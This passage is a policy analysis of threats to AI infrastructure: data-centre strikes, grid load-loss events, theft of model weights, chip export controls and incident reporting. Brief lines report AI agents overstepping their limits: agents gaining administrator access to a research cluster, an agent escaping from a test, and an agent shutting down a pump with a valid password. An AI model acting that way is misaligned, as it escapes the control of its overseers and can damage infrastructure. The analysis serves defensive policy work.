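On 1 March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. AWS initially said that "objects" had struck one site and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles had struck all three. In a later, more exact statement, quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), AWS said that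 drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain.

The damage to the AWS data centres is better established than Iran's intent to hit them. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's cloud, but a country at war has reasons to call any hit deliberate. The article also cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

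Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. If three zones did fail independently and each was offline 0.1% of the time, two would be offline together about 0.0003% of the time. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at once. Many databases keep one copy in each zone and need two copies to confirm a change before accepting it, so losing two zones stops them.

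Firefighters shut off the burning site's generators along with the mains, so backup power did not keep it running either. Kahn reports outages in banking and payments, and DefenseScoop reports that AWS urged affected customers to activate their disaster recovery plans. Such a plan needs a copy of the service in another region. Some countries require banks to keep customer data within their borders, so their regulators should decide before a war whether a bank may keep an encrypted copy abroad.

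### Power, cooling and cables

An attacker can shut down a data centre by attacking its power supply rather than the site itself. ARI considers electricity transmission the most vulnerable point, especially the substations and large transformers that serve AI sites. Many substations have little protection, and replacing a large transformer can take months. Most AI data centres have backup power only for short interruptions. Cooling also needs power, and servers that keep running without cooling overheat within minutes.

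Data centres need fibre connections as well as electricity. Traffic from many sites passes through a few exchange buildings, and cables often share a route with power lines or roads, so a single storm or digger can cut several at once. AI training is especially sensitive to disruption because thousands of chips work in step. ARI says losing 0.1% of the data packets sent between them can stall a training run.

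Governments should give priority to sites that serve essential users, which may not be the largest or most advanced ones. An interruption to a model that a hospital is using has immediate effects, whereas a stalled training run costs its owner money but engineers can restart it from a saved copy.

### How 1,500 megawatts disappeared

Data centres can also endanger the grid that supplies them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards, examined a case from Northern Virginia in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Protective equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, as it should.

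Many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, are brief, so the equipment then reconnects the line automatically in case the fault has cleared. This fault persisted, and each attempt to reconnect caused another short dip, in which voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Arrester fails |
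| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | Second attempt at one end |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Second attempt at the other end |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | Third attempt at the first end |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Third attempt at the other end |

Data centres use uninterruptible power supplies to protect their servers from voltage dips. In the common battery type, the battery takes over immediately, and the system returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Another type uses a flywheel and then a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

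Some sites also had a control that counted dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnected it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 connection points, the largest of which lost 85 MW. Many of the sites had similar settings.

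Losing customers this suddenly is dangerous because power stations keep producing electricity that nobody is using. The generators speed up, raising the grid's frequency, and the voltage rises too. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares the effect to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. In this case, frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that supports it. If the same load had returned in a disorderly way, frequency and voltage could have fallen instead.

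The utility's reconnection settings and the data centres' dip counters were each sensible and worked as their owners intended, but their combined effect was harmful. NERC had to learn about the counters by talking to the owners afterwards.

### Larger losses and unfinished rules

The problem has grown. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. The 2026 event began with an ordinary line failure, after which 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected. This raised the voltage and caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to disconnect, which showed that one loss can trigger another. (The waves add up to more than the total, perhaps because some load had already returned.) PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, inside the 30-minute limit.

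Regulation is developing more slowly than data centres are being built. In May 2026 NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions about seven recommended actions, but they face no penalty for not taking those actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

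On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decided that voluntary timetables were not enough. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December, along with rules for registering data centres. NERC's published drafts (2026) cover studies before connection, operating data, and the coordination of protective equipment. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that the draft standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. According to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026), NERC sent FERC its proposals in November.

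These standards could have exposed the clash of settings in 2024, but they leave out the most direct remedy, a "ride-through" rule requiring sites to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM does not expect NERC to issue such a rule until 2027, so it has proposed its own. If FERC agrees, new computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to comply from 16 January 2027 and existing ones a year later (PJM, 2026).

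*Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) describes similar plans from the operator of much of the central US grid. In Texas, the first sites built to a new ride-through standard are about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, who runs an energy equipment company, takes this as proof that firm rules do not slow construction. That conclusion is premature until the sites have been through a real fault.

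Data centre owners reasonably object that they disconnect to protect expensive equipment and their customers' work. But battery systems can power the servers through a 60-millisecond dip and then switch back to the grid, so many sites may be able to comply mostly by changing settings. Flywheel systems will be harder to adapt. Changing a design is much cheaper before construction than after, and PJM, which already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

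### Why stolen weights stay stolen

A company cannot recall leaked copies of its model weights, though it can reopen a damaged data centre or replace a stolen password. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already copied them.

A developer can later add safeguards, block accounts or withdraw the model, but none of this affects a stolen copy. The thief still needs suitable chips to run it, and export controls can restrict access to those chips. The state laws described earlier do not require a company to report the theft until someone is hurt.

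The size of the file gives defenders some time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The time needed to copy it is

*t* = *S* / *r*

where *S* is the size of the file and *r* is the speed of the connection. At 10 gigabits per second, copying takes about 27 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, it takes more than 18 days. A thief could shrink the file, at some cost in quality, but even a quarter of the size would need four or five days. The limit helps only if somebody is watching, and it does nothing against a person who walks out with a disk.

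### Five security levels

The usual way to measure the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop. The resources below are rough guides.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical resources |
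|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years and up to $1 billion |

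Early steps include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. The highest security level, SL5, would need isolated networks and hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights. RAND concluded that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would need help from national security agencies. ARI, citing RAND, says the necessary research remains underdeveloped.

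Companies' published commitments have mostly aimed at the middle of this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It designed them to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, and said they did not cover the most sophisticated attackers. Shortly before the release, it had narrowed its standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models with some dangerous abilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

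The law mostly requires AI developers to describe their security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights but sets no minimum standard. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and outside groups without state backing.

Insiders are hard to stop because they need some access to do their jobs. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over roughly a year. AI agents now present a similar problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Companies should therefore treat their own models as possible insiders when planning security, which the 2024 scale did not cover in detail.

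Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. According to ARI, a White House memorandum of April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind against US models. Defending against them means monitoring customers' accounts.

### What outsiders have found

Few outside reviews of weight security are public. The consultancy Gladstone AI reported in April 2025 that US AI data centres were vulnerable to both spying and sabotage. It described one attack, with details redacted, that might cost $20,000 and close a $2 billion site for six months to a year. It also quoted a former OpenAI researcher who said staff had reported a serious weakness internally and the company had left it open for months. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated. Readers cannot check the redacted attack,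 but the report gives reason to doubt a company's description of its own defences.

METR's review of the Hugging Face breach does not settle the matter, because it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

A government could require SL3 for the most capable models now and help companies towards SL4. Security at that level costs money and slows research, because staff lose easy access to the models they study. Even if open-weight models catch up within months and a stolen model soon loses its value, as critics can argue, operators need those months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. A company's unreleased models may also be further ahead of open-weight models than the ones it sells.

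The White House accord requires its signatories to hire external auditors by the end of December. These auditors could begin by testing whether a dummy file can be stolen. The company would place a file the size of its model weights on the protected systems that hold them, and a hired team, some with an ordinary employee's access, would try to extract it. The auditors could then report how much of the file the team extracted and how long the company took to notice.

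## Fitting export controls to reporting and protection

Export licensing officials can restrict the supply of chips that a thief would need to run stolen weights, and they can ask exporters where past shipments went. They could therefore learn from incident reports and share information with defenders, although no law described here requires them to do either.

### What the United States controls

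The table lists the main US rules as of December 2026. "China" here includes Macau, and most of these rules also cover other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, shipped from the US to users in China | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| Stronger chips for China, such as Nvidia's Blackwell | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
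| AI chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| AI chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence needed since 19 November, except for qualifying US-headquartered users |
| Chips in foreign data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies | Licence needed for this use |
| Advanced chipmaking tools for China | Licence needed; the Netherlands and Japan run their own controls |
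| Model weights | No licence requirement of their own in practice |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates a chip by its total processing performance:

performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, allows case-by-case review for chips with a rating below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X just qualifies at about 20,900, but the rating of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is too high at about 36,000.

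To get this review, the exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order;
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to US users;
- an independent US laboratory will test samples from every shipment;
- the buyer will screen its customers and block unauthorised remote use.

The application must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The government takes a 25% fee on the sales, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

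Oddly, under this policy a Chinese company may get a licence for H200s in Shanghai, but officials refuse by default if it wants the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia.

On 19 November Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about 26%. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Approval does not mean that the chips were delivered. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), a news article that draws on Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s.

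### Renting chips abroad

An export rule based on shipments does not cover a customer in Beijing who logs into a data centre in Malaysia, because the chips never enter China. BIS has closed this gap in two steps. On 31 May it issued guidance that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed, and lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.

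The November rule went further by regulating what a data centre does with its chips, whoever owns the data centre. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the data-centre requirement applies only after 90 days, which would be mid-February 2027. The rule's effect will depend largely on how officials interpret "significant" computing.

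*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations criticizing the drafting: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." If other officials wrote the text, the people who must answer exporters' questions may not know what it was meant to cover.

Congress may soon put parts of this policy into law. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on within days. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require companies to track exported chips and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. A former White House official told them it would also ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences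 for remote access.

The bill also contains the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking tools. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, and that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing.

### Model weights and deemed exports

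The United States came close to controlling exports of model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exceptions for companies from the US and close allies. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

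A developer may still break other export rules by sending weights to a sanctioned country or knowingly helping a foreign weapons programme. But it can generally store its best model on a server in another country without a licence from BIS, even when exporting the chips in that server required one.

Information can also count as an export without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. Explaining a controlled design aloud can also count. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. BIS left deemed exports out of the special chip requirements it introduced in 2022, but older controls on chip technology may still apply.

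Export controls affect incident response because a company investigating a breach may have foreign engineers on its team, or invite outside experts from several countries, and some of the evidence may be controlled source code. The company should check whether anyone needs a licence to see that evidence when it forms the team, because a licence can take weeks and the company cannot delay the investigation that long.

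### Reports of diverted chips

Diversion is when controlled goods reach a buyer or country that the licence or rule does not allow. Faisal reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that wants chip tracking, cites a Financial Times estimate that more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips were smuggled in three months of 2025.

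The Chip Security Act would improve the government's information, but Congress has weakened its reporting duty. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

The version Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as an amendment to the defence bill gives the department a year to write a rule, which "may include" a reporting duty (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It also changes the trigger, so that a company would report if its security check still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. This could reveal a missing chip before anyone has a tip, but a network fault could also trigger a report.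 Shepardson and Freifeld mention tracking in their account of the December text but do not say whether a reporting duty survived.

The June text accepts several kinds of check. One is an electronic "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If signals travel at speed *v* and the reply takes time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

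Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is therefore within 200 kilometres of the server, a range that includes the data centres in southern Malaysia. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so the method is hard to fool unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

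On-site audits are another option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, points out that the Act's text requires only "periodic" audits and that owners could move evidence before a predictable visit. The objection is sound. Suppose a data centre bought 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500. An inspector who arrives unannounced and asks to see 60 of the 10,000, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). With two weeks' notice, the owner could borrow the chips back.

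Some companies are acting before the law requires them to. Faisal reports that Nvidia will make foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, install software that can track processors for US government audits. This would help BIS only if Nvidia or its customers share the tracking data with it.

### Stolen weights and copied models

A report of stolen weights would be useful to BIS. If the developer knows which server received the weights, officials can find out who supplied the server's chips, warn other suppliers and look for matching orders. But no US law requires companies to report such a theft to BIS, and the state reporting laws described earlier apply only after someone is hurt.

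Distillation, which means copying a model through its answers, is harder to detect and stop. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A limit on each account would therefore not catch the campaign, so the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts share payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions.

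Export law offers little help when someone copies a model through its answers, because the copier gets no weights and the answers are rarely a controlled item. Reports could still help reveal when the same group is questioning several models, since each developer sees only its own accounts. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their chips to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Congress could extend voluntary reporting to developers that detect large-scale copying. It should limit these reports to account patterns and technical signs, because customers' conversations would reveal far more than officials need.

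### Licence terms for foreign data centres

An export licence can carry security conditions, which give the government influence over foreign facilities beyond the reach of its laws. The January rule already sets such conditions for chips going to China by requiring customer screening and physical security. The conditions listed in the rule's introduction do not include a duty to report a breach. If a Chinese data centre promised to keep unauthorised users out and later discovered that it had failed, it would therefore have no stated duty under those conditions to report the failure.

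The Commerce Department has asked for more in other cases. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said both would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would have to report a break-in.

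A useful licence for a large data centre would name a security standard, require notice to BIS within 72 hours of a break-in or a missing chip, and allow unannounced inspections. It should also require the data centre to tell affected customers, such as a developer that keeps model weights there. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, made a similar proposal for domestic sites. It argued that AI companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and that federal help should depend on meeting security requirements.

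Such terms are harder to enforce after delivery. BIS can refuse the next shipment or block spare parts, but the installed chips keep working, and the June version of the Chip Security Act expressly does not direct the department to require a "kill switch". The conditions will therefore work best on a buyer that expects to order again. Splitting a large order into stages, with each delivery dependent on the results of the previous inspection, would preserve some of BIS's influence.

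### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Export enforcement already has a working version of the safe harbor that AI policy lacks. A company that discovers its own violation can send BIS a short initial notice and then has 180 days to file a full account. It can bundle minor violations into one quarterly report. In return, BIS starts from a lower penalty:

| Type of violation | Starting penalty if disclosed | Starting penalty if not disclosed |
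|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the value of the deal | Up to the full value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

Since April 2023, BIS has also counted a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against the company. In the decision modelled earlier, the scheme therefore lowers the expected penalty for a company that reports and raises it for one that stays silent.

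Two cases show how widely penalties can vary. GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker, told BIS that a data-entry error had led it to make 74 shipments worth $17.1 million to a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's restricted list. In 2024 it paid a $500,000 penalty, about 3% of the shipments' value. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, got no credit for voluntary disclosure in a case over about $45 million in sales connected to a Chinese military university. In 2025 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

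Disclosure explains only part of this difference, because GlobalFoundries had made a mistake, while Cadence staff had concealed who the customer was. BIS said that disclosures of potentially serious violations rose by nearly 80% in fiscal year 2023, when it tightened the policy. That suggests companies respond to such incentives, but new controls on Russia and China had also created many more ways to break the rules.

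AI regulators could let developers report minor incidents together each quarter and penalise those that deliberately fail to report, as export regulators do. Halving penalties for those that come forward would work less well for AI. A chip exporter that reports itself is admitting a known offence, and the fine can reach twice the value of the deal. A developer whose agent escaped from a test may have broken no clear rule, so an offer to halve an uncertain penalty would give it little reason to report until regulators set clear reporting duties.

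### When controls hinder defenders

Controls aimed at attackers can also delay help for people defending a foreign hospital or power grid. Three exemptions in US export rules prevent much of this:

- **Published information:** technology and software that anyone can obtain are mostly outside the rules, so a public warning needs no licence.
- **Vulnerability disclosure and incident response:** the controls on technology for hacking tools do not cover telling a software maker about a flaw, or exchanging the information needed to deal with a cybersecurity incident.
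- **Authorised cybersecurity exports:** a licence exception lets companies send many security tools to most countries, with limits on government users in countries of concern.

An American researcher who finds a flaw in a Danish refrigeration controller can therefore tell the manufacturer immediately. But the second exemption refers to cyber incidents, and it is less clear whether it covers sharing controlled technology to explain why an AI agent used a valid password to shut down a pump. BIS should state that control incidents qualify.

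Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than export law. The chip rules don't stop a developer from selling a foreign utility access to a defensive model over the internet, but developers have given early access mainly to chosen partners. Only a few companies and governments know the details of the newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography. A water company in Portugal uses much of the same equipment as one in Ohio, but it belongs to neither group. Developers could give early access to each ally's national cyber agency, which would test the equipment that its own operators use.

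The November rule also creates difficulties for allies and partners. A Malaysian hospital group that wants AI chips for its own data centre now needs a licence, while a qualifying American cloud company nearby can use the exclusion if the exporter files reports. This lowers the risk of diversion but pushes local services onto American clouds, so an outage or a change of US policy would affect more of them at once. BIS could reduce the problem by offering a fast licence for small orders from hospitals, utilities and emergency services that accept inspections.

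Toolmakers' home countries bear a different cost, in lost sales to China. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Faisal. A government that has just accepted the loss of such sales at Washington's request may expect something in return, and Washington could easily offer prompt warnings about AI incidents.

The last conflict concerns the confidentiality of reports. The Export Control Reform Act generally protects licence information, and the June text would apply the same section to chip-tracking data. But that protection has limits. Mast, a committee chairman, used powers under the same act to publish the applications. An exporter that reports a suspicious customer therefore risks a congressional committee later publishing its report.

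If CISA could share a utility's CIRCIA report with export licensing officials without limits, utilities that buy foreign equipment would disclose less. A complete ban on sharing would be worse, because a report might contain the only record of the address of a server running a stolen model. The agencies could agree to share specific technical facts, such as network addresses and chip serial numbers, without the utility's name or its account of what went wrong.

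### Whether chip controls slow rivals

Chinese developers supply some of the best evidence that the controls work. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In late 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%, citing the shortage of computing. These people had reasons to lower expectations or lobby for chips, but they also had direct knowledge of the shortage.

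The licensing data support them, because exporters would hardly have asked to ship 3.4 million chips if Chinese buyers could get enough equivalents at home. Some exporters may, however, have inflated their requests because they expected cuts. Smuggling is also evidence of scarcity, since buyers rarely take legal risks for goods they can easily buy.

The small lead that remains after four years of controls is evidence against their effectiveness. AISI reported in July that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and that the gap had narrowed since 2025. If the controls were working as intended, the lead should have grown. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 for a reported $5.6 million in computing time on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US rules.

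Some banned chips also got past the controls. FDD Action cites a February Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. It adds that investigators were looking into how chips made by Taiwan's TSMC had ended up in Huawei's processors.

Neither set of evidence shows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips, and the leaks make it hard to tell whether the policy failed or officials failed to enforce it. The most plausible reading is that the controls limit how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but do not prevent them from reaching a given level of ability within months.

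Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but using one for an attack takes very few. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network at a median cost of $168. Capable open-weight models are already on computers all over the world, and export controls cannot retrieve them. Even a perfectly enforced chip control would only delay the next generation of attackers, and infrastructure operators would still have to take their controllers off the open internet.

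### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners using a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

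China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The United States concentrates on hardware and in practice does not restrict model weights, while China's draft covers models and methods. Neither set of rules covers published work, so neither would recall an open-weight model after its release. Beijing could still use "simplified" licensing to hold back the best new models. If it did, the lag between open and closed models could grow again, which would give defenders everywhere more time, but foreign utilities that rely on Chinese open models would be left without updates.

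### One theft and three instruments

A hypothetical case shows how little the three instruments currently share. A publicly traded US developer with $5 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code. Its newest model has one trillion parameters. On Monday 1 February 2027, a thief using a contractor's stolen login compresses the model's weights to half a terabyte and starts copying them out. The company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, so the transfer takes more than four and a half days, but nobody is watching closely enough to stop it.

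| Date in 2027 | Event | Who must learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Copying finishes just after midnight | Nobody |
| 8 February | An engineer notices the traffic | The company's own staff |
| 10 February | The company confirms the theft and traces the file to a rented server in Malaysia | Nobody else yet |
| 15 February | EU Code deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from 10 February | The EU's AI Office |
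| 17 February | Deadline for a stock-market filing, if the company judged the theft material on 10 February | Investors and the public, including the thief |
| 20 April | Criminals use the model against a hospital, and a patient is injured | The hospital and its regulators |
| 3 May | Investigators link the attack to the stolen model | The company |
| 6 and 18 May | Deadlines for New York (72 hours) and California (15 days) | The two states |

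The first government body with a right to know is the AI Office in Brussels, which can demand documents but has no express duty to warn an American hospital. The two states may have to wait until May, 12 weeks or more after the company confirmed the theft. The stock-market filing comes earlier but contains little that would help a defender, and the US Attorney General can delay it if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

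**Protection.** CISA can warn operators as soon as it learns of the theft, but a technician could not act on a warning that only said "a powerful model has been stolen". The developer can make the warning more specific by searching common hospital and utility equipment for the flaws the thief is likely to find, since it still has the model and has far more chips than the thief. If it had begun searching on 10 February, manufacturers would have had nearly ten weeks to prepare fixes before the attack.

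BIS can ask who supplied the Malaysian server's chips and notify individual suppliers by letter that they now need a licence for a named customer. That can happen in days, while adding a company to the public restricted list usually takes longer. If the chips arrived under a licence with security terms, the data centre might have to preserve its records and admit inspectors. Chips that arrived before the November rule may not be covered by such terms.

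BIS probably cannot stop the thief from running a single copy of the model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so four of them can barely hold the compressed weights, and one ordinary eight-chip server would run them comfortably. But running 10,000 copies would take at least 40,000 chips, and licensing officials can notice and block an order that large.

All three responses could start on 10 February if the developer made one call to a federal contact point. CISA would need to know what the model can do, BIS would need the server's address, and the FBI would need the full evidence. The contact point could send each agency only the information it needs, and a rule could prevent the report itself from being used to penalise the developer. No US law described here would require the developer to make that call.
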